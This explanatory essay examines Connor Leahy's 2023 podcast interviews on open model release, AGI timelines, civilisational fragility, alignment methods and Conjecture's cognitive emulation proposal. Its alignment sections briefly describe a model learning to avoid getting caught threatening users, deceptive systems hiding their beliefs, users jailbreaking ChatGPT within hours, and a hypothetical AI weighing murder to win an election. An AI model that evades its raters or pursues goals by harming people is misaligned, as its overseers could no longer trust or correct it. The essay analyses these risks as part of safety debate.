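# Connor Leahy's 2023 interviews on the Future of Life Institute Podcast

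## Leahy, the five interviews, and the move from open release to secrecy

Connor Leahy is a German-American artificial intelligence researcher and entrepreneur. He co-founded EleutherAI, a collective that built language models and gave them away, and then Conjecture, a company that aimed to make powerful AI controllable. Between January and April 2023, as Conjecture's chief executive, he gave five interviews to Gus Docker, host of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The interviews cover how soon machines might match human intelligence, why Leahy expected this to go badly, and what researchers, companies and governments could do about it. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to the Modern CTO Podcast, and is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI.

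The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Filan (2025) counts it among the oldest and most prominent organisations in that field. In March 2023, between the third and fourth interviews, FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training new, more powerful AI systems. The Cognitive Revolution, another podcast, mentioned the letter when it re-broadcast the fourth interview.

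A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Instead of writing rules for this, its developers have it guess each next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, while a training procedure adjusts the billions of numbers that determine its guesses. These numbers are called parameters, or weights. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI described in a 2020 paper, has 175 billion of them. Open release means publishing the weights, so that anyone can run the model, alter it and study its internal workings. Once published, the weights can't be recalled. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access through an API, which lets outsiders send text to the model and receive its output.

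Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what people want, including when they cannot check its work. In the second interview, which also circulates as *Introduction to AI Alignment and Safety*, Leahy described it more simply as the problem of using a weaker system, a human, to control a stronger one.

### The five episodes

The Future of Life Institute released the interviews in this order in 2023:

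- **19 January**, *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets*: what artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broad, human-like ability to learn and solve problems) is, how to measure progress towards it, and when it might arrive.
- **26 January**, *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile*: how AI could cause a catastrophe, whether anyone can slow or regulate it, and who should pay for safety research.
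- **2 February**, *Connor Leahy on Aliens, Ethics, Economics, Memetics, and Education*: a lightning round of short questions.
- **13 April**, *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation*: OpenAI's new model GPT-4, and Conjecture's plan to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow.
- **20 April**, *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*: which labs were ahead, which alignment methods might work, and how the public was reacting.

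FLI has published a transcript of the 19 January episode, and the podcast host Zencastr has rough, machine-made transcripts of the 26 January and 20 April episodes. The other two episodes have no open transcript. FLI's page for 2 February still shows "Coming soon" in place of a transcript, and its page for 13 April has only timestamps. The podcast app Metacast advertises a transcript of the 13 April episode but does not show it on the open page.

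### Why EleutherAI gave its models away

EleutherAI started as a joke among bored programmers in the first year of the pandemic. When people on a chat server for machine learning enthusiasts began discussing GPT-3, Leahy suggested that it would be fun to build one. Somebody answered, "This, but unironically." Leahy told this story in 2022 to Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, in the podcast episode *When hackers take on AI*. The group's history, *EleutherAI* (2022), dates the start to July 2020 and describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning.

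They needed text, engineering skill and computing power. For the text they assembled the Pile, about 800 gigabytes weighted towards scientific and technical writing, and they published that too. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that computing power was the bottleneck. Google lent the group specialised chips through a programme for academics, and later the cloud company CoreWeave let it train on new hardware in exchange for help with testing. The group produced the GPT-Neo models, then GPT-J with six billion parameters in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B with twenty billion in 2022. *EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B release* described the model as, to its makers' knowledge, the largest of its type with public weights, though it was still about a ninth of the size of GPT-3.

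The group defended all this in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which put safety research first. EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first world-changing AI would be a scaled-up version of existing models, without any radically new idea. In that case researchers could study such systems while they were still fairly harmless, and GPT-3 had already shown that models of its size did not end the world. Some of this research needs the weights, because nobody can trace the computations inside a network through an API. It also needs big models, since certain abilities appear only at scale. In 2022 Leahy added that training a large model costs a great deal once, while experiments on the finished model cost orders of magnitude less, so a group that paid for the training could open the field to academics and safety researchers with little money.

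On the possible harms, EleutherAI argued that the GPT-3 paper had done more than 99% of the damage by showing how simple such a model was to build. If volunteers with donated computers could copy GPT-3, so could any government, and keeping the weights private would stop almost nobody who mattered. EleutherAI also said that troll farms and recommender algorithms were already spreading propaganda, and it compared language models to Photoshop, arguing that society had coped with doctored pictures without banning the software.

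From the beginning, EleutherAI's release policy excluded models of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what they might do. So the case for release depended on the group's models trailing the frontier and on the frontier itself looking safe, both of which could change.

The 99% figure was not based on a calculation. It is also awkward for a group devoted to open science, because if a paper causes most of the damage, a cautious researcher should withhold papers.

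### The turn towards caution

Leahy does not retell this history in the 2023 episodes of 19 January, 26 January and 20 April, so this account takes the steps from other interviews. Those steps show a gradual shift.

Leahy was worried about AI well before he became secretive about it. In 2021, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Connor Leahy on Artificial Intelligence*, he said GPT-J was probably the best open model of its kind. He also pointed out that Google could not foresee how a small change to its map software would affect traffic in a quiet Los Angeles neighbourhood, and called it arrogant to expect control over superhuman systems. He had a day job at the time at Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that he likened to a European OpenAI, but more open about its commercial aims.

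According to Clearer Thinking, Leahy founded Conjecture in 2022 with Gabriel Alfour, whom he had met through EleutherAI. The company kept its findings internal by default. Leahy reasoned that researchers trying to make a model safer may accidentally discover a technique that makes it far more powerful, and that they cannot take it back once it is public. He still expected to publish much of the company's work after someone had checked it.

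That same year, talking to the Open Source Initiative, he continued to defend EleutherAI's releases, though with more qualifications. He said the group had never held that everything should be public, and he strongly disagreed with people who believed that. He thought the optimists had been right about electricity, but that nuclear weapons were in a different class. He gave the optimists "somewhat of an upper hand" on the language models of the day. He also granted that some of EleutherAI's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea", without saying which ones.

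Leahy's premise in that interview was that human-level AI was coming soon and would resemble current models. In 2022 this was his reason for letting people study those models, but a few months later he saw the nearness of AGI as a reason to keep quiet.

### Infohazards and publishing in the 2023 episodes

In the 19 January episode, Docker asked how to tell whether AI was getting closer to AGI. Leahy replied that if he had a true measure of this, he probably should not tell anyone, because it would serve as a blueprint or at least point builders in the right direction. Docker added that a scientific field needs something to measure progress against, so a good benchmark could speed up the work that worried Leahy.

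Leahy treated his own forecasts the same way. He gave dates but withheld the full model behind them because it included his ideas about what AI was still missing. Listeners therefore cannot check the reasoning and have to judge the forecast mostly by its author. Withholding the model is also hard to reconcile with his complaint in the same conversation that AI researchers have no predictive theory of intelligence and publish benchmarks that are meaningless without one. Anyone who found such a theory and took Leahy's advice would keep it secret, so other researchers would still lack one.

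Leahy wanted to hold back *infohazards*, meaning true information that can cause harm if it spreads. His example on 26 January was the Tylenol poisonings, in which an unknown person poisoned bottles of painkillers in American shops and killed several people. Such bottles had been sold unsealed for decades, but Leahy said that once one person had poisoned them, dozens of copycats followed. He concluded that ideas that seem obvious to a security-minded person often do not occur to people who want to do harm, so he declined to describe the AI disaster he thought most likely.

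He was willing, though, to tell a story about a government office with a large window and no protection against a drone carrying explosives, because that government had since installed defences. Computer security researchers often follow a similar rule and publish a flaw after somebody has fixed it. The Tylenol case supports this rule as much as it supports silence, since manufacturers began sealing their bottles in response to widely publicised attacks. Disclosure does the most good when a fix is achievable, and Leahy did not think anyone had one for AGI.

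By 20 April he was applying this to the whole field. Docker asked whether open publishing norms would begin to break down as the race to AGI intensified. "I hope so," Leahy said, adding that he hoped the change would accelerate. He regarded those norms as a historical accident, because AI had developed in universities with little military involvement and its best researchers had enough bargaining power to leave any employer who stopped them from publishing. He said the engineers who build stealth fighters are also excellent scientists, and they work without publishing openly.

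The comparison does show that good technical work can go on in secret. It is less clear how much the secrecy would slow anyone down, partly because Leahy attributed OpenAI's lead over Google to execution and tacit knowledge, the tricks of training large models that nobody writes down. He said this in the same episode, when Docker asked why Google could not catch up if ideas spread so easily. In 2021 EleutherAI had reasoned that a published result lets just about anyone build the model. If Google struggled even with the published literature, papers give away less than EleutherAI assumed, and withholding them would gain less time. Leahy could answer that some time is better than none, and he did think the ideas themselves spread.

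### The case for openness, and Leahy's reply in 2024

The best argument for open release is that it allows outside scrutiny. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI wrote in a statement to the US Senate that the group formed because OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the abilities, failures and biases of such models. Leahy described a case on 26 January that illustrates the point. Conjecture had compared two OpenAI models by asking each for a random number. One spread its choices fairly evenly, while the other put almost all its probability on two numbers. The researchers first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards outputs people rate well. They later learned that this model had not gone through it, at least if OpenAI was telling the truth, as Leahy put it. They had found the oddity without having the weights, but they had to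 take the company's word for an explanation that published training records would have let them check.

Another argument for open release is that some safety research needs a real model to examine. This was EleutherAI's original reason for releasing models, and Conjecture's own work on the insides of neural networks does not weaken it. The last argument is that secrecy would tend to entrench the few organisations that dominate large-scale AI research, and EleutherAI still objects to their dominance.

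Leahy and Docker returned to open-source AI in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, which FLI released on 22 November 2024. Leahy mainly expected a big company to reach AGI first by spending more on the methods it already had. But it would not have surprised him if AGI came from the open-source world, where scattered developers try wilder ideas than a large company can risk. Some open-source work had already surprised him, and he refused to name it in case he drew attention to it. He also said that Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, made AGI easier to build than Llama 2 had, and that a dedicated and very lucky group of hackers might manage it with Llama 3 and a few consumer graphics cards.

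That argument concerns the harms of release and doesn't refute the benefits. Leahy did not directly address scrutiny or safety research in this part of the conversation. As a remedy for concentrated power, he proposed instead that no private corporation should build AGI at all. His claim about lucky hackers is also nearly impossible to test, because any number of failures would be compatible with it. The direction of change he described is more persuasive. Each stronger open model gives unknown groups a more advanced starting point, and no one can withdraw the model if releasing it turns out to have been a mistake.

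As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the strongest public ones. GPT-NeoX-20B came out more than a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper and was still much smaller than GPT-3, so EleutherAI could fairly say that its model was well behind the frontier. Developers who publish weights today are much closer to it.

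## Why Leahy expected AGI soon and thought the world could not withstand it

Leahy wanted AI researchers to publish less because he thought AGI was close and would probably be disastrous. He gave most of his reasons for expecting it soon on 19 January 2023, and most of his reasons for expecting disaster a week later.

### What humans have and chimps lack

In the 19 January episode, Leahy called AGI a marketing term with no one true definition. His own definition was AI with "the thing that humans have that chimps don't". He was answering an objection, which he attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that AGI is a bad concept because no system can do everything. Leahy did not require an AGI to match DeepMind's program AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins, but he said that a system faced with the problem of protein folding should invent AlphaFold, build it and use it.

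He also had a lower standard for AGI, which was a system that can learn any task to human level or above with reasonable computing power and effort. He enjoyed arguing that GPT-3 already met it, since one can treat most office work as turning one piece of text into another. On 20 April he added that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were obviously AGI by the definitions of ten or twenty years earlier, but by then he was interested in a system powerful enough to do science and threaten humanity's existence.

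That last version makes AGI dangerous by definition. If a system counts as AGI only once it could destroy humanity, the only open question is whether AGI is coming. The AlphaFold test is more useful because it describes an ability, so Leahy has to argue for the danger separately.

### Brains, memes and software

Leahy expected sudden gains because of his view of human evolution. A human brain has the same structures as a chimp's but is three or four times larger, and he compared the human brain to GPT-4 and the chimp's to GPT-3. Selection for larger brains was so strong that human childbirth became dangerous. Yet by his account, anatomically modern humans spent some 70,000 years making hand axes and little else. He said art and new tools then appeared abruptly, perhaps in a single East African tribe, and spread.

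Leahy described a "foom" in human prehistory, slang for an explosion of intelligence after a long quiet period. Skeletons from before and after it look the same, so he attributed it to memes, in Richard Dawkins's sense of ideas that pass from one mind to another and compete. People can try many ideas within one generation, while genes need many generations to change. He expected AI to move much faster than humans had, because a program can absorb centuries of human writing, can grow without the limit that the birth canal places on human brains, and can rewrite its own design.

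Leahy warned that this was "wild speculation", and archaeologists had long disputed the idea that modern behaviour arose all at once 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. McBrearty and Brooks's *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) cites evidence of bone tools, pigment, long-distance trade and art in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. People seem to have developed these behaviours gradually. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition* says that popular books by Jared Diamond and Yuval Harari still repeat the older account, which it calls almost certainly wrong.

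Scerri and Will's *The revolution that still isn't* (2023) also finds no threshold, but it does not accept a strictly gradual account. Innovations came and went at different times in different regions, and for long periods nothing accumulated. The connected population took many millennia to reach a critical mass at which each generation could reliably build on the last.

So Leahy is probably wrong about the lone tribe, but his claim that culture mattered more than anatomy holds up well. Scerri and Will see no direct link between the archaeological record and a simple change in the brain. *The origins of human cumulative culture* supports the contrast with chimps, which have traditions and even teach one another but have not built on them beyond tools with three parts. Still, a critical mass that took millennia to reach is a poor precedent for an overnight jump. It also conflicts with Leahy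 and Docker's shared view that a big enough AI would not need other minds, because Scerri and Will give a key role to the number of people and the connections between them.

### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Leahy's other reason was that no one had a theory that could predict when AI would gain its next ability. Scaling laws relate a model's size and training to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but Leahy thought it was almost no guide to what a model can do, because on some tasks models fail almost completely until they reach a certain size and then quickly succeed. He pictured the smooth curve as the sum of thousands or millions of S-curves, each representing one ability that stays flat, climbs steeply and levels off. On 26 January he predicted that the loss graphs would show nothing unusual even as AI became catastrophic.

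*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered another explanation that spring, arguing that many of the jumps come from how researchers score models. For example, a model might earn credit for a sum with a ten-digit answer only if it gets every digit right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 0.5¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.1%. At 80% per digit the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the jump disappears.

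This weakens the claim that nobody can predict a new ability. It does less to ease the practical worry, because some uses of AI are all or nothing. A program that is 80% right may not run at all, and a plan to break into a bank that is 80% right may fail completely.

Leahy thought benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, were meaningless without a causal theory of intelligence, but he granted that they can help persuade people that AI has crossed some line. He most disliked economic growth as a measure, because Wikipedia, for example, is free and so adds nothing to GDP. Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) argues more carefully that a test can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so a small rise in score might reflect a giant leap in ability or almost no change. If Lewis is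 right, Leahy's talk of sudden gains also has a problem, because gains that look sudden on one scale can look gradual on another.

The best-known attempt to create a meaningful scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 197 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. This growth is fast, but it looks like a steepening curve, without the single explosion in Leahy's account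 of prehistory.

METR's curve has been informative even though METR has no causal theory of intelligence. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR forecaster calculated that the trend up to 2025, starting from a horizon of about five hours, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The later figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the trend's estimate was too low and still closer than a meaningless measure should have come. The forecaster's own predictions, made only a month before that post, already looked much too conservative. Leahy said he had kept having this kind of surprise.

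What the horizon measures is more doubtful. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Leahy's suspicion of benchmarks looks reasonable here, though Naam draws the opposite lesson, that superintelligence is further off than the charts suggest.

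### The joke timeline

On 19 January, Leahy gave Docker what he called his joke timeline. He put the chance of AGI at 30% within four or five years, 50% by 2030 or 2035, and 99% by 2100, with a 1% chance that it already existed and nobody had noticed. He thought two to five ideas were missing, each about as hard to find as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He thought researchers who searched in the right direction might find them all in a year.

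Leahy had reached such short timelines after repeatedly predicting that AI would not do something for years and being proved wrong. Around 2019 he decided that if he expected future evidence to keep pushing him towards earlier dates, he should move there at once. That rule is sound probability theory, but it doesn't determine how far to move, and Leahy had no formula for that.

The numbers can be checked against each other by assuming that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance *p* of arriving each year. A 30% chance over four and a half years requires (1 − *p*)^4.5 = 0.7, so *p* is about 7.6%. At that rate, the chance that AGI has arrived is about 47% by the end of 2030, passes 50% in the autumn of 2031, and reaches about 64% by the end of 2035 and more than 99% by 2100.

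So the forecast is consistent if Leahy meant 2030. If he meant 2035, the yearly chance of AGI would have to fall to about 4% after mid-2027, which is odd for someone who thought progress was speeding up. The drop could still make sense if several years without AGI would have convinced him that the missing ideas were harder than he thought.

The first deadline falls between January 2027 and January 2028, so it has not passed as of December 2026. When it does, whether Leahy was right will depend on which of his definitions one uses.

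### The market and the dead chief executive

Docker objected that if AGI had about a 25% chance of arriving within five years, AI companies should be worth far more and the businesses they threaten far less. Investors with a great deal of money at stake apparently disagreed with Leahy.

Leahy replied that a market is efficient only relative to what an observer knows. He gave the example of an assistant who learns that the chief executive of a big company has just died. The share price won't reflect the death until somebody trades on the news, so the assistant could make a fortune, though illegally. Leahy said he was in the same position, because he could see the body on the floor and hardly anyone believed him.

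The example shows that prices can lag behind the facts, but the assistant in it learned a fact from a phone call, while Leahy was relying on a theory. He had some inside knowledge because he had seen GPT-4 before its release, but that was knowledge of one model, and he inferred the arrival of AGI from it himself. Docker asked whether people in forecasting circles shared short timelines because they were in a bubble. Leahy answered that people who have all seen the dead executive will agree. People who share a mistake will also agree, and Leahy conceded that listeners might dismiss his opinion on this.

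His second, better reply was that even a market that accepted his views might not push up AI shares, because he expected the companies to kill everybody, and a correct bet on the end of the world would pay nothing. That explains why share prices might reveal little about the risk of extinction, but not why investors would ignore the profitable years before it, when by Leahy's own account companies would be using AI for clerical work and coding.

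### A fragile world

In the Future of Life Institute episode of 26 January, Leahy argued that civilisation could not cope with AGI. He started by claiming that societies handle small and medium shocks well and very large ones badly. He counted the 2008 financial crisis and COVID as medium, and thought the world had seen nothing truly big since the Second World War. He said that people smooth out daily trouble but suffer a rare collapse as a result, and complained that governments were cutting spending on pandemics just after a warning. He also said humanity had come through worse, including the Black Death, so his premise better supports a prediction of a terrible century than one of extinction.

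Leahy next argued that terrible attacks are rare because most people don't want to hurt strangers, and the few who do are mostly not very capable and end up in prison. He said society depends on this more than on locks and guards. His example was the Tylenol poisonings, before which unsealed bottles were safe mainly because nobody had tried to poison them.

The example also shows that fragility has limits. Manufacturers could respond to the first attack by adding seals because nearly everyone survived and could learn from it.

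Leahy thought AI would break the protection by supplying ability without scruples. He asked Docker to imagine a system no cleverer than an average person that has read every book, never tires and runs as many fast copies of itself. Someone who wants to be president will not normally consider murdering the incumbent, but a system told only to maximise the chance of winning might list murder among the options. Leahy saw no reason why it would hesitate. He said he had asked people in intelligence and security how they would defend against an enemy with a hundred loyal sociopaths as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, and they had no answer.

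But in the question, only the attackers have the hundred geniuses. If defenders have them too, the outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defence, which varies. A seal is cheap once somebody has thought of it, while a defence against a new disease might take months to develop.

Leahy's final premise was that humanity would get no second try. Scientists usually learn by failing and trying again, but the first critical failure with a very powerful AI could be the last. Leahy acknowledged that researchers might practise on weaker systems, and much of the disagreement is about how well that practice would carry over to more powerful ones.

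Leahy compared the situation to Los Alamos, where he said physicists calculated a 30% chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and went ahead anyway. That account is wrong. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, sets out the Los Alamos analysis and concludes that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature, because the heated air would lose energy to radiation faster than the reactions supplied it. The actual history better illustrates Leahy's complaint that AI developers, unlike the physicists, had no theory with which to check the danger in advance.

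When Docker suggested that the main worry was people using AI as a tool for bad ends, Leahy said that would be one of the better outcomes. He talked about misuse to show officials that the world is fragile, because they readily accept that hostile states exist. He mainly expected a scenario with no malicious actor, in which companies would train larger and more general systems, customers would use them for harmless work, and the systems would then start taking actions nobody had intended or could explain. He compared this to humans developing culture, which was never a goal of evolution.

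The two scenarios need different evidence. Misuse requires only a capable tool and an owner willing to do harm with it, and many people would be willing. Leahy's main expectation also requires that training can give a system goals its makers did not choose, and that those goals are harmful enough to matter. Conjecture found that an OpenAI model had two favourite numbers, which is some evidence that training can produce unchosen goals but no evidence that such goals would be harmful.

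### Papers, dishwashers and cars

In the Future of Life Institute episode of 20 April, Docker tried to get checkable predictions from Leahy. He asked whether AI would publish credible papers before it could empty a dishwasher. Leahy thought fooling reviewers was already easy, so they narrowed the question to papers that were correct and interesting. Leahy said AI would probably produce those first.

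AI models have since produced such papers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the early work, so this isn't quite the process Docker described, in which a detailed prompt is followed by a finished paper. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts from October come closer. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model mostly worked from a single prompt for each problem.

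Robots have been slower. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reported that humanoid robots from the company Figure completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The trials did not include dishwashers, so they don't show whether AI wrote good papers before a robot could handle a dishwasher. Leahy and Docker also never said whether one successful demonstration would count or the robot had to manage in any kitchen. Leahy was right that AI would write good papers while housework was still hard for it.

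He also said that once AI could do real science, it would be "too late", with little time left, if any. AI's mathematical research in 2026 has proved him wrong if he meant that disaster would come at the same moment, but the question is still open if he meant that too little time would remain to make AI safe. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised a METR assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI was doing AI research.

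On the other hand, mathematics is unusually easy to check, and scientists must also choose what to work on. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. An AI that invents AlphaFold when faced with protein folding would also need that sort of judgement.

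Leahy's most memorable prediction was that the world would end before more than 10% of cars on the street were autonomous. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has roughly 4,000 cars and hopes to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). There are more than a billion cars in the world, so 10% means at least 100 million. Even if Waymo's fleet kept growing fivefold every 14 months, it would not reach that number until about 2034. The prediction is still undecided, and nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true. It also commits Leahy to less than it seems to, because cars are replaced slowly and the world could end many years from now without proving him wrong.

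## Leahy's verdicts on alignment methods, and the cognitive emulation proposal

Leahy thought the first serious failure of a very powerful AI might leave no chance to try again, so he wanted an alignment method that would work the first time. In the Future of Life Institute episode of 20 April 2023, he reviewed the main candidates and expected none to be ready soon enough. He described the core problem as making a powerful system do complicated things reliably when nobody understands the system, fully specifies the task or supervises the work. He called this a giant version of the principal–agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of hiring someone whose work you can't judge.

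### What a thumbs-down teaches

Docker began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI was using on its chatbots. A language model that has already learned from a large amount of human writing produces answers, and people give each one a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Developers use the ratings to train a second model that predicts which answers people will like, then adjust the language model's parameters to make such answers more likely. In a model the size of GPT-3, an adjustment is a list of 175 billion small changes. In the 26 January episode, Leahy asked why anyone would expect to recognise human preferences in such a list.

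On 20 April Leahy imagined a model that threatens a user and gets a thumbs-down. It might learn not to threaten users, but it might also learn not to get caught threatening them, to use fewer full stops, or to avoid the word "green". He expected it to learn a mixture of many such lessons, and he knew of no theory that could predict how the model would then behave in a new situation. He compared RLHF to training an alien with a clicker, and to raising a tiger from birth and trusting it until it mauls you.

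More ratings would remove some of these lessons. If harmless answers containing "green" earn a thumbs-up, the model has no reason to avoid the word. But "don't threaten users" and "don't get caught" lead to different behaviour only when the rater misses the threat, and a rater who misses it won't give a thumbs-down. Sharper raters would catch more threats, but Leahy's problem would remain for those they couldn't notice.

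As evidence that training can teach unintended lessons, Leahy cited Conjecture's random-number test, in which an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions chose two numbers unusually often. He guessed that something in the training examples happened to favour them. According to OpenAI, that model had not gone through RLHF, so the test supports a broader complaint about training by example rather than one about RLHF in particular. Leahy said newer models trained on more data no longer had the quirk.

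Leahy was happy for companies to use RLHF to make their products nicer, but he objected to calling it alignment. He expected Paul Christiano, one of the method's main developers, to agree.

### Security mindset

Docker suggested that the field had made progress only once researchers had real systems to work with, and that the decade of theory before 2017 had achieved little. Leahy answered that the theorists had been about three people in a basement with no funding, yet had predicted a good deal and clarified important concepts. He wasn't sure the larger field had achieved more since.

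That is a fair defence of the theorists, but it doesn't show that experiments teach nothing. Leahy's own best examples, including the two favourite numbers, came from people experimenting with real models.

He also refused to count better behaviour as partial progress. Hiding a password file two folders deep will defeat some attackers, he said, but nobody would call it security. Bad encryption would at least be an attempt at the right problem, and other people could find its faults. When Docker asked whether Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was less aligned than ChatGPT, Leahy said, "Not in the ways I care about." He argued that a method 10% better than a rival's doesn't save anyone if it still fails against a truly dangerous system.

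This reflects what computer security people call a *security mindset*, which Leahy defined as assuming that a system is unsafe until someone proves otherwise, whereas ordinary paranoia assumes the reverse. He granted that nobody can live like this all the time, but thought it necessary for a powerful AI. A small hole in a wall may never matter if attackers probe at random, but it will matter if a clever attacker is looking for it.

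Leahy proposed a severe test for OpenAI: no one on the internet should be able to find a prompt that makes its model say something the company forbids. In June 2023, on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, he repeated the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that OpenAI had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, but Twitter users had got round this in two hours.

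A strict standard is reasonable for a system with many users, even if they only probe it at random. If a safeguard fails once in a million attempts, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. In ten million attempts, a failure is almost certain. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one failure would do.

Leahy's test is less convincing as a measure of alignment. It shows whether people can trick a model, not whether the model has harmful goals of its own. A model could be easy to trick without having harmful goals, or have them and still resist every trick. No amount of testing can show that a safeguard will never fail. Leahy allowed an exception where a good theory explains why a remaining hole is harmless, but nobody had such a theory for neural networks.

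Docker's best objection was that computer security is full of holes and the world has survived them. Leahy replied that the world survived because the hacked systems couldn't have ended it. By that reasoning, imperfect safeguards can be good enough for a weak AI system, and the strict standard matters only once a system could cause a catastrophe. Later in the episode, Leahy said developers couldn't work out from any theory where that point lies, so he compared each new release to a round of Russian roulette.

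### AI feedback, interpretability and theory

Docker asked whether AI systems could rate other AI systems in place of people. Leahy asked where the safety would come from. He thought the extra layers only moved the difficulty around until the designers could no longer see it, and cited a saying among cryptographers that anyone can invent a code too complex for them to break themselves. This is somewhat too dismissive, since an AI rater could read more output than any person and might notice threats that people miss. But if it learned its standards from human ratings, it could have picked up the wrong lesson too, so someone would have to check the rater.

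Leahy was more favorable toward *mechanistic interpretability*, which means working out the computations inside a trained neural network. Conjecture did this research, and he recommended it to newcomers who didn't know what else to work on. He thought it might supply tools for solving alignment, but he didn't regard it as a solution itself. He said that whether a network is a black box depends on the observer, and that someone with good enough theory and tools could understand how it works. He also thought many researchers in the area were making simplifying assumptions they shouldn't.

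Docker pointed out that researchers were just beginning to understand clusters of neurons in GPT-2, a 2019 model, while companies were already moving on to much larger ones. Leahy didn't expect interpretability to catch up in time, and he said the same of Conjecture's own proposal. He expected RLHF never to work at all. On Clearer Thinking, he guessed that the world's best physicists could understand neural networks in about ten years if they worked on them instead of string theory.

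Leahy was more tentative about two theoretical programmes, and warned that his summaries of both were straw men. Christiano, at the Alignment Research Center, was working on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a system to reveal what it really believes, even if it is deceptive. A solution would help when a rater misses a threat, because the rater could ask the system about it and get a true answer. Leahy thought the problem was probably too hard. He also found Christiano too optimistic in general, but admitted that Christiano usually had good counterarguments when Leahy raised this.

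The other programme belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Its researchers wanted a mathematical account of what an agent is, what it would mean for one to be aligned, and how a system could know that its successors would be aligned too. Leahy thought much of this work was very good, and that it had a bad reputation because some of its technical bets failed. He would probably have worked on something similar if he had 50 years to spare. He did not think he did, so he looked for a compromise between MIRI's formal theories and the black boxes that the big labs were training.

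### How cognitive emulation was meant to work

The compromise was cognitive emulation, or CoEm. Leahy and Docker spent most of the 13 April episode discussing it, including whether customers would want human-like AI and how it might help align superintelligence. Conjecture had set out the idea that February in *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal* (2023).

A CoEm is a system of many parts. Some may be neural networks and others ordinary software, and together they solve problems in steps that a person could follow. Conjecture wanted an AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Each part had to do what a human reasoner would do at that point, with no hidden side effects, but Conjecture didn't intend to simulate neurons.

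Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Large language models are mostly Magic, and so is much of human intuition. The company accepted that a CoEm would need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and to mark where it was used. It compared this approach to Rust, a programming language that protects against certain memory errors by default and makes programmers label any code where they switch that protection off.

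The design was also supposed to keep the system's abilities within human limits. Users discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only long after its release, so nobody could have said in advance what it might do. Laws and workplaces are already suited to human abilities, and Conjecture hoped they would also suit a machine that stayed within them. As a test, Conjecture proposed that you should be able to replace the people in any arrangement with CoEms without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves.

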